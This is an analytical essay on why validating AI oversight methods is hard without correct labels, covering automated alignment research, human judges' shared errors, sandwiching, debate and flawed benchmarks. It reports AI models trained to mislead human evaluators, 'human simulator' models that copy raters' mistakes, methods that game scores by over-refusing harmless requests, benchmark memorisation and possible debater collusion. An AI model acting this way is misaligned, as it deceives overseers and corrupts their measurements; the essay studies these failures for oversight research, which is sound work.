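$$P(B) = \frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3 + 0.1\times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

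so the method changes the label to B. If the student gives B only a 55% chance, the result is about 0.34 and the label remains A. When the student's preferences are all this weak, the method mostly returns the labels it was given.

This seems to be roughly what happened with Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels meaningfully. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a single-token choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might have worked better, but they did not try this.

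An overseer could have measured the strength of these preferences before training, without any correct labels. Weak preferences would have been a sign that this method would do little, but strong ones would not have been enough to justify using it, because a model can strongly prefer the wrong reply.

### Separating the search from the test

Anthropic's next study of automated researchers, from August 2026, separated the search more fully from the final test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The study has the same problem of a search that optimises a score, but it isn't a weak-to-strong experiment because no weak supervisor labels the data.

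For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve a small model of roughly two to seven billion parameters on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0.

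The researchers then used other evidence to choose and test the methods:

| Purpose | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the search | PGR on both chat tests | Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour |
| Choose among the leading methods | No separate dataset | A benchmark the agents never saw |
| Test the chosen method | Mathematics and coding, with retuned settings | Petri, an automated behavioural audit |
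| Test it at a larger scale | One method on Claude Sonnet 4 | The chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger |

In Petri, a language model invents difficult conversations with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each one from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The researchers did not use Petri scores to choose methods in this part of the study, so those scores are a cleaner test than the benchmarks.

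The method that scored highest in the search beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten behaviours. The chosen methods also improved the Petri scores for almost every behaviour and conversation length. For deception, the researchers repeated the training on a model about 4.5 times larger, and the gain persisted.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search with only one benchmark, which directly tests how badly a search can overfit. On a benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks it had not been optimised on, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

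Searching on several benchmarks at once seems to matter a great deal. Wen and colleagues had recommended this after seeing how unevenly their own methods transferred, and these results support that advice. The results also suggest that luck helped the agents' chat method transfer as well as it did.

A higher search score still didn't always mean a better audit. The researchers ran Petri on methods from different positions in the ranking for two of the behaviours:

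| Method | Petri score, deception | Petri score, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the improvement. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one, and the method near the bottom did worse than no training, even though its search score was positive. With only four methods for each behaviour, we can't tell whether the gains stop or just become too small to detect. But an overseer who kept optimising the search score past the middle of these rankings would have gained little that Petri could measure.

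### What the August design leaves untested

The unseen benchmarks differed from the search benchmarks to varying degrees. For prompt injection, the researchers moved from simple text tasks to an agent that uses tools. For power seeking, they used different games from the same benchmark, and for privacy, a different part of one of the search benchmarks. If the way a benchmark was built creates a shortcut, other parts of it may have the same shortcut. Petri is a useful check on this because its scenarios don't come from the benchmarks, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives the ratings.

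A search can also raise its score by weakening something the researchers measure badly. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. They used 200 to 300 test items for each, so a drop counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check could therefore detect a collapse in ability but miss a substantial loss.

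Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best score among methods that passed all the checks was 21.6. The researchers caught this because they had thought beforehand to measure refusals, but they could not have caught a side effect they hadn't thought of.

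That search optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The same is true of the study's production experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. That 65% is the validation score that was optimised, and the study reports no separate test of the winning attempt. The agent also searched on the production model itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method discovered on a small model will work on a much larger one, which is where the April method failed.

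The larger models in the main experiments don't settle that question either, because the deception method came from a two-billion-parameter model and a model 4.5 times larger is still small. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Finally, both studies used tasks whose results could already be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves hard-to-supervise tasks, where convincing results can contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks and present their findings as evidence about failures that existing benchmarks or audits can measure. If people had scored the results using their own judgement, the agents would have been optimising for whatever those people found convincing,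 and the search could have rewarded results that they wrongly judged to be good.

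## Why ordinary human judgement is a poor validation signal

An overseer without correct labels could ask people to mark the student's answers. Their marks can identify the better of two models even if some are wrong. How misleading the marks are depends partly on how often the markers are wrong, but more on whether the models make the same mistakes as the markers.

### Random, systematic and shared errors

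Random errors are unrelated to an item's content, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors follow a pattern, as when raters accept a wrong answer because it is long and well written. Test labels can also contain the same errors as the training labels, usually because the same people, or people with the same weaknesses, supplied both.

Take a set of yes-or-no questions and a judge who is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of the model's. A model with accuracy $a$ then gets a score of

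$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

The first term covers items that the model and the judge both get right. The second covers items that both get wrong, which also count as agreement because there are only two possible answers. A 90% accurate model agrees with the judge on 74% of items and an 80% accurate one on 68%, so the better model's measured lead is 6 points instead of 10.

If a judge's errors are independent of the models' errors, they don't change PGR on average, because they shrink the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, a supervisor, student and ceiling with true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% would appear to have accuracies of 62%, 68% and 74%, and the PGR would still be 0.5. The errors do make the measurement less precise. Measuring an accuracy of about 85% to within 3 points takes roughly 544 correct labels, but about 2,440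 labels from this judge, even if the overseer knows exactly how often the judge is wrong. Adding judges helps, since the majority vote of five such judges is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent of one another.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model may make them too. If the model is wrong on a share $e_m$ of the items, the judge on a share $e_j$, and both on a share $b$, the model's score is

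$$1 - e_m - e_j + 2b$$

Suppose one of the model's errors moves from an item the judge gets right to one the judge gets wrong. The model's accuracy stays the same, but it disagrees with the judge on two fewer items. The table compares a 95% accurate model whose errors are independent of the judge's with an 80% accurate model whose errors overlap with the judge's to varying degrees.

| Errors of the 80% accurate model | Items that it and the judge both get wrong | Its score | Score of the 95% accurate model |
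|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the judge's | 4% | 68% | 77% |
| Half of them on items the judge gets wrong | 10% | 80% | 77% |
| Identical to the judge's | 20% | 100% | 77% |

The less accurate model ranks higher once the overlap exceeds 8.5% of the items, which is less than half of its errors. Majority voting doesn't prevent this, because if five judges are all fooled by the same long answers, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

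If the judge also supplied the training labels, training pushes the model towards the last row, where it imitates the judge perfectly. That model is 80% accurate but scores 100%, so an overseer who trusted the test would choose it over the 95% accurate model. Collecting more labels from the same judge would make the overseer more certain of the wrong choice.

The confidence loss is a real example of this. Where it made OpenAI's student models more accurate, it also made them agree less with their supervisors, so a test graded by the supervisor would have ranked many of the better students below the worse ones.

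Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, and crowd workers checked the flagged items, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average across the datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In the ImageNet validation set, about 6% were.

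On the mislabelled images, larger classifiers matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the corrected labels less often. The errors were too few to change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. But Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

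This is the opposite of OpenAI's finding that larger students copy a small model's mistakes less. The image classifiers were presumably trained on labels with the same kinds of error as the test labels, so the more capable ones could learn the labellers' recurring errors along with the categories. The study may also understate the problem, because its algorithm looks for labels that differ from a model's predictions and will tend to miss mistakes that the model makes too.

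### Reporting what a person would say

Burns and colleagues link their results on imitation to the human simulator problem described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2022 technical report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. A human simulator is a model that answers with what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. A model can become one without any intention to deceive, because predicting what the raters would say fits their labels best.

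Suppose reviewers label 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe. 200 of the programs have a security hole, and the reviewers catch half of these without raising false alarms, so they are right 90% of the time. One model reports the holes it finds. It detects 95 of the 100 that the reviewers caught and 95 of the 100 that they missed, also without false alarms, so it is 99% accurate. A second model predicts the reviewers' labels perfectly, so it is 90% accurate and finds none of the holes they missed.

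If the same reviewers mark the test, the human simulator scores 100%. The other model scores 90%, because the reviewers count 95 of its correct warnings as false alarms. An overseer who looked at the disputed programs would see it repeatedly warning about code the reviewers believed to be safe, and might well conclude that it was unreliable.

Testing a model against ordinary human judgement would give a human simulator a perfect score, even though that is the model the overseer most needs to reject. Nobody knows how readily future models will become human simulators, but the test has this flaw however likely that is.

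### How often people miss errors in code and answers

Recent evidence on programmers suggests that people make systematic errors fairly often, so the damage from them may not be small. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, along with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two the code passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input.

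The participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had also told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. But they resolved the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved it, so an overseer could not have made these judgements much more reliable by keeping only the confident ones.

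Participants resolved the defect 8% of the time on one task and 75% on another, as we would expect if certain kinds of mistake are hard for most people to see. Skill also mattered, with success rates of 17% among the six beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved as on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

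Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the second situation is closer to checking a model that is usually right.

The researchers planted the defects, and participants had to repair them as well as notice them, so 39% isn't an exact detection rate for real mistakes. But each task was a single function with written requirements, which should be much easier to check than most work an overseer would worry about.

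An older study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people's judgements can get worse as training makes a model's output more convincing. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models of seven billion parameters, which are tiny by today's standards, to score well on rewards designed to resemble human approval. People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

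For the reading task, 35 evaluators were given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The table shows the percentage of all judgements that were wrong and the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

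| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

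The training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. An overseer who relied on these evaluators would have recorded clear progress. In one of the reading experiments, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. In the researchers' examples, wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one.

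How the models came to be misleading is in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model in training saw only a short extract, and 86% to 88% of the extracts lacked enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by becoming persuasive. For programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

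Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

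I find this criticism convincing about the training. It matters less for validation, because a validation signal has to work on badly trained models as well as good ones. The evaluators also had error rates of 31% to 43% before the reinforcement learning, so the flawed rewards didn't cause those errors, although the short time limits must have contributed to them.

### Why a second group of raters may not help

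Having one group of people label the training data and another mark the test avoids shared errors only if the two groups make different mistakes. In the programming experiment, the evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but 0.49 with the correct answers. If their errors had been independent, we would expect a correlation between evaluators of about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure implies that they tended to be wrong about the same programs.

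To see how this could affect a test, suppose the judgements are yes-or-no answers and half of the programs are correct. A correlation of 0.49 with the truth then corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, and a correlation of 0.63 between evaluators means they agree on about 82% of the programs. A model that perfectly imitates one evaluator would score about 82% when a different evaluator marks it, while a 95% accurate model with independent errors would score about 72%.

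These figures are only an illustration, because the real evaluators gave degrees of confidence. Some of the overlap probably arises because certain programs are hard for everyone, rather than from a shared habit such as testing only simple inputs. An overseer would face the same problem either way. The imitator scores higher even though the person marking the test had no part in producing its training labels.

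People who use AI tools to check AI work may introduce another kind of overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked expert scientists to assess AI-written reviews of research papers. One expert wrote about a criticism of a paper's code, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code," and the criticism apparently came from another Claude model. Another expert agreed with an AI reviewer but admitted not reading all the code. It isn't clear how common this was, but where it happens, a label that looks like an independent human judgement may repeat a model's mistake.

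### Persuasive arguments and promising ideas

An overseer can at least run code, but may have little to go on when judging an argument except how good it sounds. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can increase without becoming more accurate.

In four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in text conversations, most of them with an AI system or a human persuader. On British policy questions, AI systems changed people's views more than any group of humans. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance.

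The more important result for validation is that people barely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When limited to messages of human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

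These people were discussing contested policies, and some of them might have caught more false claims if checking had been their job. The study is therefore weak evidence about careful fact-checkers but quite good evidence about raters who read a fluent explanation and record an impression. Raters also usually give their verdict straight away, which is a problem for an overseer because AI's effect on attitudes was 12.9 points straight after the conversation and fell to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

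Expertise doesn't remove the problem if experts have to judge work before its results are known. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out one idea for a study of language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers received ideas at random within their chosen topics. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand without knowing where they came from, and other reviewers scored the finished projects.

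| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before the experiments, but lost that lead afterwards. Si and colleagues can't conclude that the human ideas were better in the end, because the final differences were not statistically significant when they counted each idea once. However, the AI ideas' scores fell by more, and that difference was statistically significant. Random error is a poor explanation for it, since it would not consistently raise one group's early scores. The reviewers seem to have overrated something about the AI ideas that became clear only through the experiments. Current models may produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but an overseer would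 still need the experimental results to find out.

### When the correct label is a preference

Reward modelling complicates validation because the "correct" labels are human judgements. In OpenAI's experiments on chat preferences, even the strong ceiling came from training on raters' choices, including any mistakes in them.

Disagreement among raters limits how high any model can score. Suppose for every pair of replies, three quarters of raters prefer one and a quarter prefer the other. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 62.5% of the time. A model that always picks the reply the majority prefers will match a randomly chosen rater only 75% of the time, so a score well below 100% doesn't prove that the model has failed to learn what people prefer.

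This kind of disagreement probably doesn't explain why students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on chat preferences. If it is spread evenly across the test items, it shrinks the differences between the supervisor, student and ceiling in the same proportion, as the independent errors did earlier. That makes PGR noisier but not lower on average. Noisy training labels could still affect how well each of the three models learns.

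PGR also can't reveal mistakes that the raters share. Imagine 1,000 pairs of replies in which raters choose the worse reply 100 times because it is longer. Measured against the raters' choices, the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling 90%. Two students are trained on the supervisor's labels:

| | Student that shares the raters' mistakes | Student that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the raters | 85% | 80% |
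| PGR against the raters' choices | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Share of pairs in which it picks the better reply | 75% | 90% |

The first student agrees with the raters on 850 pairs, but both the student and the raters are wrong on 100 of those, so it picks the better reply 750 times. The second disagrees with the raters on 200 pairs and is right on the 100 where they are wrong, so it picks the better reply 900 times. PGR ranks the two in the wrong order, and a student with a PGR of 1 might have learned all of the raters' weaknesses.

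The table applies only if one reply is better regardless of what the raters think. That is clearly the case for factual accuracy or the safety of code. But if the question is which of two tones users find friendlier, their answer is the ground truth, and a representative sample of users is a reliable enough signal. Many chat ratings combine both kinds of question. A rater who prefers a friendly reply with a false statement in it may be both reporting a real preference and making a factual mistake.

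### Where ordinary judgement is good enough

Human judgement is also adequate when checking is easy. A person can confirm that a timetable has no clashes or that a key opens a lock without knowing how anyone found the solution. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed the checks, but many of them missed silent defects.

For yes-or-no items, a judge's error rate can show whether it is accurate enough. Whatever pattern the errors follow, a model's score can differ from its true accuracy by at most that rate, and the measured difference between two models can be off by at most twice that rate. If a judge is wrong on 1% of items, a measured lead of 5 points means a true lead of at least 3, apart from sampling error. If the judge is wrong on 20%, a model with a measured lead of nearly 40 points could be the worse one.

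Less accurate judges can still be useful if their errors are independent of the models' errors and the overseer knows how often they occur, because the overseer can then correct the models' scores. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a score of 74% corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 90%. But the correction is sensitive to mistakes about the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right only 75% of the time, the same model will score 70%, and the formula, which still assumes 80%, will estimate its accuracy at 83%.

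The overseer needs some items with correct answers to find out how often the judge is wrong, and whether the judge and the student are wrong on the same items. These items have to resemble the rest of the test, because a judge who does well on easy programs may do badly on hard ones. A modest number of correct labels could then make a much larger set of cheap human judgements usable. But the overseer would have to repeat the comparison for each new student, since a student trained on human labels may share far more of the judge's errors than the previous one.

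## Validation signals more reliable than unaided human judgement

To check a judge or a student, an overseer needs answers from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. Experts can supply some of these answers, and program tests, formal proofs or later events can settle others. AI assistance may also make ordinary judges more accurate. Each of these methods works only on some questions and has its own errors.

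### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The experts take no part until the end, when their answers show how well the supervision worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability at the task falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

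In one of Cotra's examples, a language model has read far more medical research than any clinician, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken material. Non-experts have to get it to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. Clinicians then judge the advice, and if it is poor, the researchers change the oversight technique and start again. They want a technique that works on the first attempt, because overseers of a superhuman model would have no experts to judge its output.

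Sandwiching experiments use real people as supervisors, so they include the human errors that weak-to-strong experiments lack. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version run at Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY with help from a 52-billion-parameter chatbot they knew was unreliable. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

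| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts, or for readers with no time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone, but the experiment was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The results also come from only four people per task, excluding one unusually strong participant from each group. Even the answers the four were jointly most confident in were wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

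In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the MMLU data and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose people know 40% of the answers and the model gets 65% of the remaining questions right. Together they score 79%, without anyone catching a mistake by the model. The advantage of combining their answers disappears once the model can answer everything the people can. The reanalysis isn't conclusive, since people may have talked for longer about harder questions.

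In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know, including evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions. The model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer.

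The oversight technique did poorly, but the result shows why sandwiching is useful. The researchers had the answers, so they could see that the technique had failed, whereas someone who saw only the rise from 55% to 71% would have thought it had worked.

Sandwiching can test oversight of open-ended work as well as multiple-choice questions, provided that someone is expert enough to judge the work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert directs a model that writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document. Sandwiching is less suitable where experts and non-experts want different things, because the experts' answers are then not simply corrections of the non-experts' mistakes.

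### When no single expert knows the answer

Experts can help with a question that none of them can answer alone. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements like this, called complementary labels, to evaluate models when none of the right answers are known.

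The basic calculation is short. Suppose each question has $K$ options, and for each question a specialist rules out one wrong option, chosen at random from all the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $a$, it picks the excluded option with probability

$$q = \frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

so its accuracy is $1-(K-1)q$. With four options, a model that picks the excluded option on 5% of questions is 85% accurate. The estimate is noisier than one from full answers, and in this case it takes more than three times as many questions to reach the same precision.

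The weak point is the assumption that specialists exclude wrong options at random. They will probably find absurd options easiest to rule out, and a capable model avoids those anyway. If specialists excluded only options that the model never picks, the model's estimated accuracy would be 100% however often it was wrong. The overseer would need some questions with known correct answers to measure how far the specialists' choices depart from random.

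### Assisted judges

Experts are scarce, so researchers have also tried to help ordinary judges. A model can write a critique that points out flaws in an answer. The judge can decompose a question into smaller ones that are easier to check. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer.

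Bowman and colleagues' participants worked out a simple form of decomposition for themselves. They asked the model for specific facts before asking for its overall view, and they asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions. Recchia and colleagues taught these strategies to all their participants, who still did worse than the model alone. Because the study had no comparison group without the instructions, we can't tell whether the instructions helped a little or not at all.

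Half of the participants in that study also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. They were clearly more accurate, however, on questions the model had got wrong, and those are the errors an overseer most needs to catch. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

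More research time isn't a reliable remedy either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check the model's long answers online. Participants were more confident in the answers afterwards, even when they were wrong.

The results for debate with human judges are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and found that it raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among judges who began with mainstream scientific views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

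In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people across five experiments, choosing them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

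The contrast is less clear than it looks. The debate group began 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points ahead, but that is only slightly more than the standard error of the difference for the group sizes the percentages imply (92 and 80 people). A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on a two-option question is also a very weak validation signal. Even if the judge's errors were independent of the models', a 10-point difference in accuracy between two students would appear as a 1.5-point difference in the judge's scores.

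Combining people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted several people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped predict whether people were right, unlike in the study of programmers who missed silent defects. Judgements made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

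**Debate with AI judges.** A language model is a much cheaper judge than a person, but debate did not consistently help the models that Carro and colleagues tested. These are some of the results for models that judged without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
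| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = .068), but the fall for Gemma is too large to dismiss. An overseer who had tried debate only with GPT-5.2 as the judge would have had no evidence that the same procedure could leave another judge no better than chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was the same setup without the critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

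| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

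The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In those cases, the judge accepted wrong answers less often. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before using the method. This is sensible, but they identified the conditions from only five pairs of models, and checking whether a critic beats a judge requires correct labels. Assisted judging therefore still needs ground truth. Like those of weak-to-strong training, its results vary by task and model, so it needs the same kind of validation.

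The gap in ability between judge and model also matters. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate did best of four oversight games when that gap was the same, but that success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. The debate experiments also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

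### Program tests and answer keys

A mechanical check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a numerical answer with a key, replaces a human judge who could be swayed by flattery, fatigue or a long explanation. But people write these checks, and several audits in 2026 found that they had made mistakes far more often than benchmark users had assumed.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each problem to remove unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

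In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

These errors can make a weaker model rank higher, because some models can get around them from memory. OpenAI found that leading models from three developers could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and such a model may know the hidden function name. Suppose the tests for a fifth of a benchmark's problems reject every solution except the original one. A student that can solve 80% of the fairly tested problems, but has memorised nothing, scores 64% overall. A student that can solve only 60% of them, but has memorised the original fixes for the unfairly tested problems, scores 68%.

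The choice of problems to audit also affects which faulty tests turn up. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, which is the right place to find tests that reject good solutions. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be among the problems the model passed.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter chose 286 suspicious tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

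By the time of the audit, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes were probably incomplete solutions that weak tests didn't catch, and others may have been lucky guesses about hidden requirements. The top scores therefore partly measure something other than the ability to write correct code.

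Expert mathematicians made similar mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after people had reviewed the flags. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. Even in the hardest tier, where mathematicians had put in the most effort, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal.

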